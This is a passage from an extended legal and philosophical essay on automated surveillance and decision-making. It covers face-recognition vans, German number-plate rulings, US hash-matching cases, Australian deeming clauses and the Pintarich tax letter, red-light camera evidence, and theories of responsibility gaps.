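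Judges and scholars disagree about whether scanning a woman's face in the street intrudes on her if no person sees the image. If it doesn't, police hardly need a reason to scan her or anyone else there, but if it does, even a perfect reviewer comes too late to prevent the intrusion. Some of the arguments lead to a different conclusion if the software wrongly matches her to a wanted stranger and an officer looks at her face.

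### "Not a sentient being"

The American judge Richard Posner gave the simplest argument that a machine's scan does nothing to the person scanned. In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005), he defended the National Security Agency's monitoring of American citizens outside the law that normally governs intelligence wiretaps. The government gathered far more data than its officers could read, so computers first searched it for names, addresses and phone numbers that might have intelligence value. Posner argued that this sifting can't invade privacy because a computer "is not a sentient being". He thought it even protected privacy, because it kept officers from reading most of the data.

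The same reasoning applies to the van. Police could instead post officers in the street with a book of 10,000 photographs and have them stare at everyone, which would be more intrusive and much less effective. With the software, an officer looks at the woman only if it wrongly flags her, and she loses no privacy until then. In the imaginary crowd with 17 false alerts, 17 innocent people would lose some privacy and the other 99,963 would lose none.

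Posner wasn't much troubled by the officer's look either. He saw only one valid reason to forbid people from inspecting the data that computers had selected, the fear that officials would use it to blackmail or intimidate political opponents. He thought this unlikely because American officials leak so much that an abuse would soon become public. Matthew Tokson's *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, a 2011 article in the *Iowa Law Review*, describes how the FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King for years and passed details of his private life to governors, journalists and later his wife. Posner could answer that secrets lasted longer in the 1960s, but exposing an abuse helps the victim only if it happens before the damage is done.

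His argument also works better for a scan that police delete than for one they keep. American intelligence agencies have used an official definition that counts electronic data as "collected" only once someone has processed it into intelligible form. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, compared the stored data to a library in which few of the books are ever read. The security writer Bruce Schneier replies in *Surveillance by Algorithm* that nobody would say a friend with thousands of books in his house had collected only the ones he had read. If police kept the woman's picture for a year, an officer could learn next spring that she had been outside the clinic, even though nobody looked at the picture today.

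### Germany changes its mind

Germany's constitutional court at first reached a result close to Posner's, but for a different reason. Drivers had challenged laws in the states of Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein that let police use cameras to read number plates and check them against lists of wanted vehicles. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008), a scan didn't interfere with a driver's rights if the system checked the plate promptly, found no match, and deleted the data at once without a trace, keeping it anonymous until then.

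The judges were worried about how officials might later use the data. If the system deleted a plate immediately, officials had nothing to use, so the interference began only when a plate matched and police could store it and act on it. The drivers still won, because neither law clearly defined the purpose of the scans or limited them enough.

Under the 2008 ruling, the woman outside the clinic has no grounds to complain about a scan that finds nothing. A wrong match is a less clear case, but Germany's highest administrative court decided in a later Bavarian case that it isn't an interference either, because the officer looks at the picture only to correct the machine's mistake and then deletes the data.

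The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) holds that scanning a number plate interferes with the driver's rights even if the scan finds nothing and the system deletes the plate number at once. A man who regularly drove between his homes in Bavaria and Austria brought the case to stop Bavarian police from scanning his plate. The court abandoned its own earlier view by five votes to two.

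The main reason is that police scan innocent drivers on purpose, because they can't find a wanted car without checking the others. The court still makes an exception for data that a system picks up incidentally, for purely technical reasons, and deletes anonymously without officials having any interest in it. That exception might cover a camera that counted cars and briefly captured their plates, but it can't cover one that compares every plate with a police list.

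The judges also reasoned that the driver can continue her journey unhindered only because the police lists contain nothing about her. She has had to pass a test, even if she didn't notice it. The court said people in a free society should be able to move around without the state arbitrarily registering them and without having to prove that they are law-abiding. The use of a machine didn't help the police's case, because automation lets them check many more people.

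On this view the van intrudes on everyone in the crowd, including the 99,980 people who aren't wanted. A reviewer who rejects false alerts can reduce the number of wrong stops, but not the number of people the van intrudes on. The court wanted judges to assess the scan in the same way whatever its result, so the woman has the same complaint about it on both days. Anything police do with a match is a further interference, which she suffers only on the day the software flags her.

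This seems a better account than the 2008 one. Posner is right that no one learns anything about the woman, but a person can object to a check without fearing that someone will learn a secret. Most people would object if police stopped everyone in the street to compare their faces with wanted posters, even if the officers forgot each face immediately. The scan is much less of a nuisance, which makes it a less serious intrusion but still an intrusion.

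An interference isn't necessarily illegal. The Federal Constitutional Court thought it mattered that plates are public, that the check takes seconds and that nobody learns of a plate that doesn't match. But the scans were also secret and affected people who had given police no reason to check them. The court concluded that police may scan plates only on specific grounds and to protect something important, such as life, liberty or valuable property. Police must also record their reasons, which Bavarian law hadn't required. A driver who never learns of a scan can't challenge it, so a data protection officer or a court needs a record to examine.

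The reversal also affected speed cameras, which people had not thought of as police searches. An ordinary speed camera photographs only the cars that break the limit, so the court treated it differently from a plate scanner. A system that measures average speed, however, has to recognise every car at both ends of a stretch of road. Lower Saxony was testing one, and the state's data protection commissioner demanded its immediate shutdown the day after the court published its decision. The LfD Niedersachsen's *Landesbeauftragte fordert* (2019) argues that the ruling had removed the legal basis for the trial.

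Face recognition should need at least as strong a justification as number-plate scanning. One point the German court counted in favour of plate scanning was that the cameras don't target anything as personal as a face. *Facial recognition technologies in the public sector* suggests that the limits in that decision apply to face recognition with even greater force. The German ruling covers people whom no officer ever checks, whereas in *Bridges* the English judges asked whether an officer's check could excuse a police force from testing for bias.

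### When the telephone company automated

American judges considered a version of this question much earlier, when they asked whether people give up their privacy by letting a company's machine handle information about them.

In 1976 Baltimore police suspected Michael Lee Smith of robbing a woman and then making threatening calls to her. At their request, and without a warrant, the telephone company attached a device that recorded the numbers dialled from his home. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to three, that this wasn't a search. The court reasoned that someone who voluntarily gives information to a company accepts the risk that the company will pass it on to the police, a rule now known as the third-party doctrine.

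Smith admitted that he would have had no case if he had asked a human operator to connect the call. The judges called the switching equipment "merely the modern counterpart of the operator" and refused to reach a different result just because the company had automated the job.

He did point out that an operator can remember any number a caller gives her, whereas the equipment keeps only what the company has programmed it to record, and companies didn't usually record local calls like his. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the company was free to record the number, and that if its choice mattered, constitutional protection would depend on how a private company billed its customers.

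Applied to the woman at the clinic, that reply would make the prompt deletion of her template irrelevant, because the camera's operator could have kept it. The rest of the reasoning fits her badly, since she didn't choose to show the van her face the way Smith chose to make a call. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in his dissent that even Smith hadn't really accepted a risk, because people have no realistic alternative to using a telephone. They have even less choice about showing their faces in public.

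Tokson disputes the comparison between a machine and the operator. Online companies handle almost everything people write, read and search for, and if a machine counts as a person, the third-party doctrine removes protection from nearly all of it. He argues that people whose information reaches only automated systems lose no privacy that the law should recognise, so they still have that privacy when police ask for the data. He reviewed how internet users think and behave, partly through his own survey, and found that they distinguish sharply between people and machines.

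Tokson and Posner agree that machines don't invade privacy, but they draw opposite conclusions. Posner concludes that the government may let machines sift through information. Tokson concludes that the government can't claim a company's machine has already ended a person's privacy. Under Tokson's argument, the woman would be protected if the van belonged to a shop and police wanted its pictures. She couldn't object to the scan itself, but she could object to an officer looking at her after a wrong match.

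If a government could decide case by case whether a machine counts as a person, it would win nearly every time. It could treat a company's machine as a person when it wanted the company's records, and its own machine as a tool when it wanted to scan a crowd. Courts should at least require it to take the same position in both cases.

### Files that nobody opened

American appeal courts have recently had to say exactly what a human look adds to a machine's, in cases about child sexual abuse material. Google and other companies search their users' files for pictures that they already know about. The process has several steps:

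1. A trained employee looks at a picture in one user's account and judges it illegal.
2. Software calculates a hash from the file, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and the company adds it to a list.
3. Another user uploads a file, and its hash matches one on the list.
4. The company reports the file to a national clearing house, which forwards it to the police. Often nobody at either organisation opens it.
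5. A police officer opens the file without a warrant.

The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government but not by companies. If a company has already searched something, police can repeat that search without a warrant, but they need one to go further. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Maher* (2024) explains the two Supreme Court cases behind this rule. In the first, from 1980, employees opened boxes of films that had reached the wrong address and read the labels. The FBI went too far when it then watched the films with a projector. In the second, from 1984, delivery company staff found bags of white powder in a damaged parcel. An agent could look at the bags without a warrant because it was virtually certain that he would learn nothing new.

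The agent had also tested the powder chemically, which the staff hadn't done. The Supreme Court allowed that too, because the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

A hash match could count as a search of the user's file by the company, or only as reading the file's label. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit compared the officer's look at the file to the chemical test, because opening the file just confirmed what the match had suggested. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit rejected that comparison but still required no warrant. It reasoned that hashes are so reliable that the officer was virtually certain to see the same picture an employee had seen at step 1.

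The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021) conflicts with both. Google had reported four email attachments by general category, without describing what they showed. The officer opened them and described them in detail in his application for a search warrant. This gave the government new information, which it used to get the warrant and then to prosecute Luke Wilson. The officer was also the first person to look at Wilson's own attachments. A Google employee had presumably seen the same pictures in another user's account, but Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so that earlier viewing didn't affect Wilson's rights in his own files. The court overturned his conviction.

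In *Maher*, the Second Circuit went further, reasoning that even if the hash proved beyond doubt that two pictures were identical, it couldn't show what was in them. An officer had to open the file to learn how many children there were, roughly how old they were and whether the suspect appeared too. For the same reason, the court rejected the comparison with the chemical test, which gives only a yes or a no. If the report had been wrong, the officer would have seen something private and perhaps embarrassing. The court still upheld Ryan Maher's conviction because police had reasonably believed they didn't need a warrant.

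In 2026, two more courts disagreed over whether police need a warrant to open files that software has flagged but no company employee has opened. In *United States v. Lowers*, Google staff had opened 31 of the 156 flagged files, and a detective opened at least three of the others. The Fourth Circuit held that she needed a warrant, as she would have for papers in a filing cabinet. It let the conviction stand because the link between her search and the later evidence was too weak. Bloomberg Law's *Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Circuit Says in Widening Split* (2026) reported the ruling in March. Four months later, the Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026).

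| Appeal court | Case | Warrant needed? | What the officer's look adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* | No | Confirmation that the picture is illegal |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* | No | Nothing, because an employee has seen the same picture |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* | Yes | A description of the picture, and the first look at this user's file |
| Second Circuit | *Maher* | Yes | Details that a hash can't contain |
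| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* | Yes | The first look inside a private file |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart* | No | A closer look, but nothing materially new |

The Eleventh Circuit offers the fullest defence of relying on a computer's hash match. A digital picture is a long series of ones and zeros, and opening the file only makes a computer display them as colours. The hash comes from the same ones and zeros, so in the court's view it "*is* the content" rather than a label on it. The court also thinks that the scope of a private search depends on which files it covered, not on how closely anyone examined them. It adds that a computer comparing hashes is less likely than a person to confuse two pictures.

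The last point is surely right, but the claim about content isn't convincing. The court itself calls the hash a one-way transformation, which means nobody can turn it back into the picture. An officer with only the hash couldn't say whether the picture showed one child or three. The argument in *Miller* is better, since an employee had once seen the same picture. But police can't consult that employee's memory, and in Maher's case Google apparently hadn't kept the original. The officer who opened the file was the only person able to tell a judge what was in it.

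Requiring police to get a warrant before looking at the image wouldn't stop many investigations. The Second Circuit thought a hash match may well give them strong grounds for one.

### Why a face is a harder case

The courts that trust the machine do so because two different files almost never share a hash. *Miller* cited odds of one in 9,223,372,036,854,775,808. If a company's list held ten million hashes, a number chosen only for illustration, the chance of an innocent file matching any of them would be

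10,000,000 ÷ 9,223,372,036,854,775,808, or about one in 900 billion.

A face match shows only that two templates are similar, and the police van wrongly flags about one innocent passer-by in 6,000.

Google's tool for videos can flag a file that matches only partly or has been slightly altered. Google sent 19 reports about Stephen Johnson's files, which nobody at Google had opened, and a detective then opened three or four of them without a warrant. In *United States v. Johnson* (2026), the D.C. Circuit said it knew of no court that had treated an inexact match as a private search. It declined to be the first and upheld the conviction on other grounds. The reasoning in *Miller* and *Brillhart* therefore gives little support for treating a face match as if a person had already made the identification.

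These cases are only partly comparable because they concern private files, whereas the woman's face is in public view, and an officer who looks at it in the street isn't normally carrying out a search under American law. But the cases still help show what happens when a person looks. When the software wrongly flags her, the officer learns things that the score can't contain, such as that she is crying, who is with her and which door she is about to enter, even if he rejects the match at once.

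A precise match can also repeat a human mistake. If the employee at step 1 misjudged a harmless picture, the software would flag every later copy of it. In *Lowers*, the judges noted that they had no evidence of how accurate Google's reviewers were. A shop's watchlist has the same weakness if a manager adds a customer by mistake.

In Richard Brillhart's case, the Eleventh Circuit left open whether a company's search needs any human involvement, because an employee had seen the original picture. A court would face that question directly if software judged new pictures by itself.

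### Keeping a person in the loop

In *Unblinking Eyes* (2012), the philosopher Kevin Macnish compares security cameras watched entirely by people with fully automated ones and with systems that combine the two. He prefers the combination, usually with as much automation as possible without making the system less effective. Automation can protect privacy, because an operator who sees only the moments the software flags has fewer chances to stare at people out of boredom, prejudice or sexual interest. But software makes mistakes, and its designers can build their own prejudices into it.

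His arrangement is almost ideal for the woman whose template the software deletes, because no operator ever watches her. If the software wrongly flags her, an officer examines her face, so she loses some privacy but gains a chance of avoiding a stop. That chance was about four in five with Edakoth and colleagues' reviewers and one in two with the Kent students who saw a "same" label. Most people would probably let a stranger look at their face for a better chance of avoiding a stop.

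The trade-off gets worse if police lower the match threshold because a person reviews the matches. By Mansfield's estimates, lowering it from 0.60 to 0.56 would make officers examine about 51 more innocent people per 100,000 passers-by, even though the review is meant to protect them from the machine's mistakes. Macnish's case for partial automation is sound only if the threshold stays strict and the reviewers are good.

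Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, is more worried about people whose images no person sees. *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (2019), his report for the organisation, starts from the fact that most security footage used to go unwatched because paying enough people to watch it was too expensive. Software removes that limit. Stanley expects that people who know a machine is judging their every move will start avoiding harmless behaviour it might misread.

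The ACLU argues in another piece that an observer's intelligence matters mainly because it affects what information about us gets flagged or kept. A crude system may miss a lot, but it isn't necessarily safe, because it can still send an officer after the wrong person.

How much machines chill behaviour is uncertain. The law review article *People Can Be So Fake* (2010) describes measurable effects on people who use computers with human-like features, even when experimenters carefully explain that no person will see the results. This suggests that a human observer isn't always necessary. But the effect came from machines that resemble people, unlike a camera on a van. Tokson's finding that internet users care much more about human observers than automated ones also suggests that machines have a weaker effect.

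Knowing that vans often park nearby might put the woman off going to the clinic, but one deleted scan that she never hears about can't have done so. A promise to delete her scan would reassure her only if she believed it, and she has no way to check. The wrong match would do more damage, because she would remember being stopped and might tell her friends. Stanley's argument is therefore about the practice of scanning rather than any single scan, and it gets stronger as the cameras spread.

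The artist Trevor Paglen goes further and doubts that a person seeing the image is still the important event. In his essay *Invisible Images* (2016), he claims that machines now make most images for other machines, with people seldom involved. He gives no figures, so "most" is hard to verify, but police cameras fit the description. Even if officers in the Western Australian trial had reviewed ten times as many alerts as the published arrests and errors suggest, more than 99.9% of the faces would have passed without anyone comparing them with a photograph.

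Paglen argues that such images exist to do something rather than to show something. The scan of the woman's face has served its purpose once she passes the van without being stopped, even though no one has seen it. He would think Posner's question, whether a sentient being looked, is the wrong one to ask about a system that sorts people.

The wrong match supports his argument in a way that matters for human review. The software flagged the woman because two lists of numbers were similar, but the officer sees two photographs. He can judge whether the faces look alike, but not why the software matched them. The software can also act without him. A shop could connect it to the door so that the lock stayed shut whenever a face scored above the threshold. The shop would then be treating the woman as a thief without anyone having seen her, and by Posner's or Tokson's reasoning, she would have lost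 no privacy.

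## Who answers for a decision when nobody looked at the image?

A shop door can lock someone out after a face match, and a traffic camera can fine a driver, without anyone looking at the image. Governments faced the question of who is responsible for automated decisions long before face recognition, because their computers have handled benefits, taxes and visas for decades. They usually answer it with a law that defines who counts as having made the decision.

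### The official who is "taken to have" decided

Under section 101B of Australia's *National Health Act 1953*, a minister or senior official can arrange for a computer program to make decisions. The person responsible for the arrangement "is taken to have taken the administrative action". Lawyers call this a deeming clause. It treats the decision as that person's even if they never studied the case, so anyone who wants to challenge it knows who is responsible. The same person can replace the program's decision if satisfied that it is incorrect.

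Australia has had a similar clause for visas since 2001, according to LSJ. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) write in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* that the country's laws contained 46 such clauses by 2024. They complain that Parliament added them piecemeal, many without any safeguards. OPC, the office that drafts Australia's federal laws, tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that any new clause must name a natural person, by job title, as ultimately responsible. This is usually the minister or the head of the department. But the guidance also allows the clause to name an agency with its own legal personality, which leaves no individual responsible.

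A minister can be formally accountable for thousands of decisions she will never see. Under Section 101B, she "may" correct a mistake, but the section doesn't require her to look for any. It therefore mainly helps people who already know that something went wrong.

Deeming also suits some decisions better than others. Equipment can record whether a traffic light was red, but deciding whether a shopper is behaving suspiciously takes judgement, which naming a responsible manager doesn't supply. Even so, an Australian government bill on disability support, as introduced in 2026, let computer programs exercise discretion, make evaluative judgements and even form "a state of mind", according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Parliament has since passed new laws for the disability support scheme, according to NDIS (2026).

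The country's visa system is more cautious. Computers help to grant visas, but a human officer always makes the decision to refuse one, the Home Affairs department said in The Koala News' *Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system*. Under the same rule, camera software could clear people by itself, but only a person could penalise them.

### A letter that decided nothing

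Without a deeming clause, a court may find that nobody made the decision. In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest for paying late. He asked the office to waive the interest. A tax officer discussed the debt with him and keyed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter. The letter stated that the office agreed to accept $839,115.43, including estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. The officer didn't read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him it had issued the letter by mistake, and it refused to waive most of the interest.

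In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant this payment would settle the whole debt, but Pintarich lost two to one. The majority held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had decided to give Pintarich time to pay, but had reached no conclusion about waiving the interest. He wrongly believed he had no authority to waive so much. The letter therefore announced a decision that nobody had made, and Pintarich could not rely on it to pay about $318,000 less than his account showed.

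AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority in *Pintarich* took its test from an earlier migration case. That case was about when a tribunal member's decision became final, and nobody doubted that he had thought about it. Justice Kerr, who dissented in *Pintarich*, accepted the test as a description of how people usually decide things, but thought it might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Under his test, a letter from the tax office, sent by the officer handling the case, would count as a decision, but a tax demand from a dog catcher would not.

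Kerr compared the letter to one that an official dictates, gets back with a mistake in it and signs without checking. The official can't later deny that it was a decision by saying he meant something else. Kerr also worried about the bank, which had lent money based on the letter. The majority thought such cases would seldom arise, but Kerr doubted this, given how much agencies now rely on computers.

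The dissent is more convincing. The officer couldn't change the template's wording or its interest figure, according to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*. People made the relevant choices earlier, when the office adopted a template staff couldn't edit and let letters go out unread. The majority looked for a conclusion in the mind of whoever handled the case, which let the organisation escape the consequences of its own system. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court, Australia's highest, refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018.

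The same reasoning could hurt a driver who complains about a camera fine and receives an automated letter cancelling it. The authority might say that nobody decided to cancel the fine. The driver could likewise argue that a fine nobody considered isn't a decision. But a fine notice is often only an accusation that she can dispute in court, and a deeming clause would defeat her argument anyway.

### The owner pays

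Traffic law handles the lack of a human reviewer in another way. A camera behind a car photographs the number plate but not the driver's face, so lawmakers make the owner account for who was driving.

In New South Wales the law treats the person responsible for the vehicle as having committed a camera offence unless they name the driver or show, for example, that someone had stolen the car. In Britain the keeper has to say who was driving, and refusing is a separate offence. New York makes the owner liable for a red-light camera penalty even if somebody else was driving with permission, but keeps the penalty off the owner's driving record.

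Under these rules, the authority doesn't have to compare faces, and the owner is usually the person best placed to know who had the car. The rules are hard to defend for serious penalties, because an owner who lent a car to a friend hasn't driven badly. New York's version deals with this by imposing a monetary penalty that doesn't affect the owner's licence.

All of them assume that the camera identified the right car. If software reads a muddy 8 as a B, a stranger gets a notice requiring her to pay or name the driver. She can do neither honestly, because nobody was driving her car there. She needs the photograph, which would probably show a car of a different make or colour.

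### One red light in Inglewood

California fines the driver rather than the owner, so a picture of the driver's face matters. The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Goldsmith* (2014) documents one fine from start to finish. A camera in Inglewood photographed Carmen Goldsmith's car approaching a junction at 53 miles an hour when the light had been red for 0.27 seconds. A second photograph, taken 0.66 seconds later, showed the car in the junction.

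| Stage | What happened | Who saw the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2009 | The camera took three photographs and a 12-second video | Nobody |
| Collection | Technicians from Redflex, which maintained the camera, retrieved the files over the internet | Possibly a technician |
| Before posting | A police officer reviewed the photographs, as the city's procedure required | The officer, the first person expected to look |
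| Trial | A traffic commissioner convicted Goldsmith and fined her $436 | The commissioner, a police witness and Goldsmith |
| Appeals, to June 2014 | Three courts upheld the conviction | Judges reviewed the use of the pictures as evidence |

California law requires police to review and approve every red-light camera citation, so an officer looked at the photograph before Goldsmith's citation went out. But the officer hadn't seen the car in person, and neither had the only trial witness, an investigator in the red-light camera unit. Goldsmith objected that the photograph hid the driver's right eye and part of the forehead. The commissioner was satisfied that it showed her, a judgment as difficult for him as for any other reviewer of a stranger's face. He seems to have been right, since her lawyer later conceded that she was in the picture.

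The prosecution relied partly on a legal presumption that a printout accurately represents the images and data stored in a computer. The Supreme Court of California interpreted this to mean only that the print function worked. If the camera's clock were wrong, an accurate printout would still show the wrong time, so the prosecution couldn't use the presumption to prove that the clock was right. The presumption, the investigator's account of how the system operated, and the photographs themselves were together enough for the court to admit the evidence.

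Goldsmith also argued that the date, time and other data on the photographs were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and used in court to prove that they are true. The judges disagreed, because under California's rules only a person can make a statement. Goldsmith therefore lost a protection because no person had recorded the data. If an officer at the roadside had written down how long the light had been red, Goldsmith could normally have objected to the note unless the officer came to court to answer questions. He couldn't cross-examine the camera, and the court didn't require anyone from Redflex to appear in its place.

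Drivers can still produce evidence that the equipment was wrong. Goldsmith's lawyers said this was unrealistic for people who usually defend themselves and can't spend thousands of dollars on experts. The judges answered that traffic defendants have the same right to call witnesses and demand documents as people accused of more serious offences. They do, but few will pay an expert more than the fine. Viktors Rekte brought an expert, who testified that a camera site didn't comply with the state's manual on traffic signs and signals, according to Justia's *California v. Rekte*. The trial court convicted Rekte anyway, but an appeal court reversed the conviction because the only evidence of guilt was inadmissible, according to Midpage's *People v. Rekte*.

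California also restricts the camera company. A city can't pay the company per ticket under newer contracts, and can't let it choose the sites or approve the fines. The city can still let the company inspect the equipment and certify that it works, though a driver who suspects a faulty camera would probably want someone else to check it.

The local partnerships that ran British speed cameras used to have a financial reason to avoid disputes. *Visual accountability* (Neyland and Coopmans, 2013) describes research in ten of them. The partnerships received income from penalties that drivers paid directly, but nothing if a driver disputed the penalty in court and lost. Staff talked about their "flash to cash" rate. Many of the partnerships sent the photograph only if the driver asked for it, while the notice explained at length how to pay. Few drivers asked, so most must have paid without seeing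 the photograph.

### Is anybody to blame?

These legal rules determine who has to pay or respond, but they don't show that the person deserves blame. Some philosophers think nobody deserves blame for what certain machines do.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine that learns from examples causes harm, it can be unfair to blame either its operator or its programmer. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and know enough about how it will behave. A machine that learns can follow rules that no programmer wrote and no operator can predict, so the operator lacks control and the programmer can't foresee the harm. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

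Face recognition fits part of this description, since even Mansfield couldn't find out why one volunteer matched five strangers. But a police force that knows the error rate knows roughly how many false alerts a crowd will produce, even if it can't predict which innocent people will match. It can choose the threshold and whether anyone reviews the alerts, and it is responsible for those choices. Matthias could reply that responsibility for an error rate isn't the same as blame for one man's humiliation, especially if the threshold was sensible. That seems right, but the man can still have a fair claim to an apology and some money.

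In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps. A culpability gap exists when something bad happens and nobody deserves blame or punishment. A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved can't explain to others, or even to themselves, why they acted as they did, as when a guard can only tell a customer that "the system flagged you". A public accountability gap exists when officials can't give a proper explanation to a court, a parliament or the public. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design and run a system don't know that preventing harm is their job, or lack the means or motivation to do it.

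The division is useful because a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Paying the customer doesn't explain why the guard stopped him, and sacking the guard gives the people who set the threshold no reason to change it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that poor organisation and weak laws cause these gaps, as well as learning machines. The template in *Pintarich* caused them without any machine learning.

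In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, after which operators took much of the blame although their instruments gave misleading information about a stuck valve.

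Elish's idea doesn't excuse everyone who works with a machine. The detective in Robert Williams's case could have checked where Williams was on the day of the theft, so he had real control over the arrest. Australian aged-care assessors are closer to what Elish describes. They interview older people, and a computer tool then sets the level of support. iTnews reports that people whose health had got worse received less support and that assessors couldn't override the result. Angry families will deal with the assessor rather than the tool's designer.

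A deeming clause can create the opposite problem. The minister can fix the system, but a single mistake is unlikely ever to affect her.

### A shiny floor and an ethics board

The sociologist Daniel Neyland watched engineers try to build accountability into a surveillance system from the start. *Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System* describes the €2.8 million European project, which aimed to develop "ethical" video surveillance for airports and a railway. The software looked for people entering forbidden areas, people moving in the wrong direction and abandoned luggage. To protect privacy, operators would see text alerts instead of a wall of screens. They could click an alert to watch a few seconds of video, then mark it relevant or irrelevant.

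The operators and their managers objected that a clip of an abandoned bag didn't show who had left it or where that person had gone, and that they were still responsible for keeping the airport safe. The engineers responded with a tool that traced a person or object backward and forward through the recorded video. This let operators do their job, but it also showed them more of the people the project had promised to hide.

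The software kept mistaking the glare on shiny airport floors for abandoned luggage, and the engineers had to change the code. At one stage the parts of the system couldn't communicate, and fixing this took 114 emails and four long conference calls in a month. Anyone who asked then who was responsible for an alert would have found several organisations still arguing over how the system worked.

Neyland reported on this to an ethics board, which met three times and included a member of the European Parliament, data protection officials, academics and civil liberties campaigners. Members asked whether the system profiled people and how long it would keep a tagged suspect's features. In response, the engineers could make sure that nobody could load a person's measurements into the system in advance, and that the system deleted such measurements along with the video.

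The board could ask useful questions because Neyland told it about design changes as they happened. A finished brochure would have left out details such as the floor. But the board depended heavily on Neyland, who was also part of the project, and one member asked how he could remain impartial. The board also represented the public in general, so a passenger whom guards had wrongly stopped would have needed someone else to complain to about that alert.

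Such passengers may not know that software was involved. Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to iTnews. MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026) explains that a new duty on automated decisions applies from 10 December 2026 to agencies and companies under the country's Privacy Act. In September the MP Kate Chaney went further and introduced a bill for a mandatory framework covering government decisions, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

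### A wrong fine and a wrong ejection

Two invented cases in which nobody looks at the image show how different rules would work. In the first, a bus-lane camera misreads a plate, and a woman whose car was parked at home gets a £70 fine in the post. In the second, a shop's software matches a man to somebody on the shop's list of shoplifters, and a guard reads a text alert and makes him leave.

**The organisation that uses the camera** is the easiest to identify. It chose the threshold and decided to act without a reviewer, so it could have prevented both mistakes. The council can cancel the fine as soon as an employee looks at the photograph. The shop's customer will find it harder to challenge the decision, because in many places a shop can ask people to leave without giving a reason. He may have to rely on data protection or discrimination law, or on a regulator, as Rite Aid's customers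 did.

A court can hold an organisation responsible without finding an individual employee guilty. In 2005 London police, who were not using face recognition software, mistook Jean Charles de Menezes for a terror suspect and shot him dead. Prosecutors charged the Metropolitan Police as a body under health and safety law, and a jury convicted it. However, an organisation can treat a penalty as a running cost without anyone inside it changing anything.

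**The vendor** knows the most about the software and is the only one who can improve the algorithm. But neither mistake proves that the product is defective. Every plate reader misreads some muddy plates, and a false match may be well within the error rate that the shop accepted when it bought the system. The woman would need an expert to prove a defect in a dispute over £70. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, includes software and doesn't require proof of negligence. It compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a wrongful fine or an embarrassing ejection wouldn't qualify by itself. It makes more sense for the council or shop to pay the victim and then recover the money from a vendor that supplied bad software or misleading test results.

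A named official could be very useful to the woman if the official can cancel fines and has to answer her letter. The shop could likewise name a manager. Naming someone junior who can't change the threshold or switch the system off does harm, because that person takes the blame for mistakes they couldn't prevent. A good test is whether the named person could stop the same mistake from happening again.

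**Strict liability** means that the organisation pays whether or not it was careless. The woman would get her £70 back and perhaps a fixed sum for her trouble, and the man would get a fixed sum for being ejected. Neither would have to prove anything about thresholds or neural networks, which matters when a claim is too small for a lawyer to take on.

It could also give the shop a reason to employ a reviewer. Suppose that it scans 3,000 customers a day on 360 days a year and wrongly flags 1 in 6,000. That makes 180 wrong ejections a year. With a payment of £200 for each,

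yearly cost = 180 × £200 = £36,000.

A reviewer who caught four in five false matches would cut the cost to £7,200, so the shop could spend up to £28,800 a year on reviewing and still save money. But if only one customer in ten claims, the saving falls to £2,880 and the shop will probably not pay for a reviewer. The payment would therefore have to be automatic whenever the shop discovers a mistake, or large enough to make up for the people who never claim.

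Strict liability for the organisation looks like the best starting point for small, common harms like these. But money doesn't give the man an explanation. A named manager who has to look into the alert and write to him could provide one. Blaming an individual should require that they had the time and authority to prevent the mistake and didn't use them.

### What somebody has to keep

Each kind of claim depends on different records.

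| Who answers | Records a claim needs | Is the image needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Threshold, review rules, known errors and a log of the alert | Yes, to show what went wrong in this case |
| Vendor | Software version, settings, scores and test results | Yes, at full quality, so that an expert can repeat the comparison |
| Named official | What they had power to change and when they learned of errors | Only to correct the individual decision |
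| Organisation, under strict liability | Proof of the fine or ejection and that it was a mistake | Yes for the fine, perhaps not for the ejection |

The woman with the fine needs the photograph because it is the best proof that the car wasn't hers. The council should keep it at least until the deadline to appeal has passed or, if there is an appeal, until it ends. Goldsmith's appeal took more than five years.

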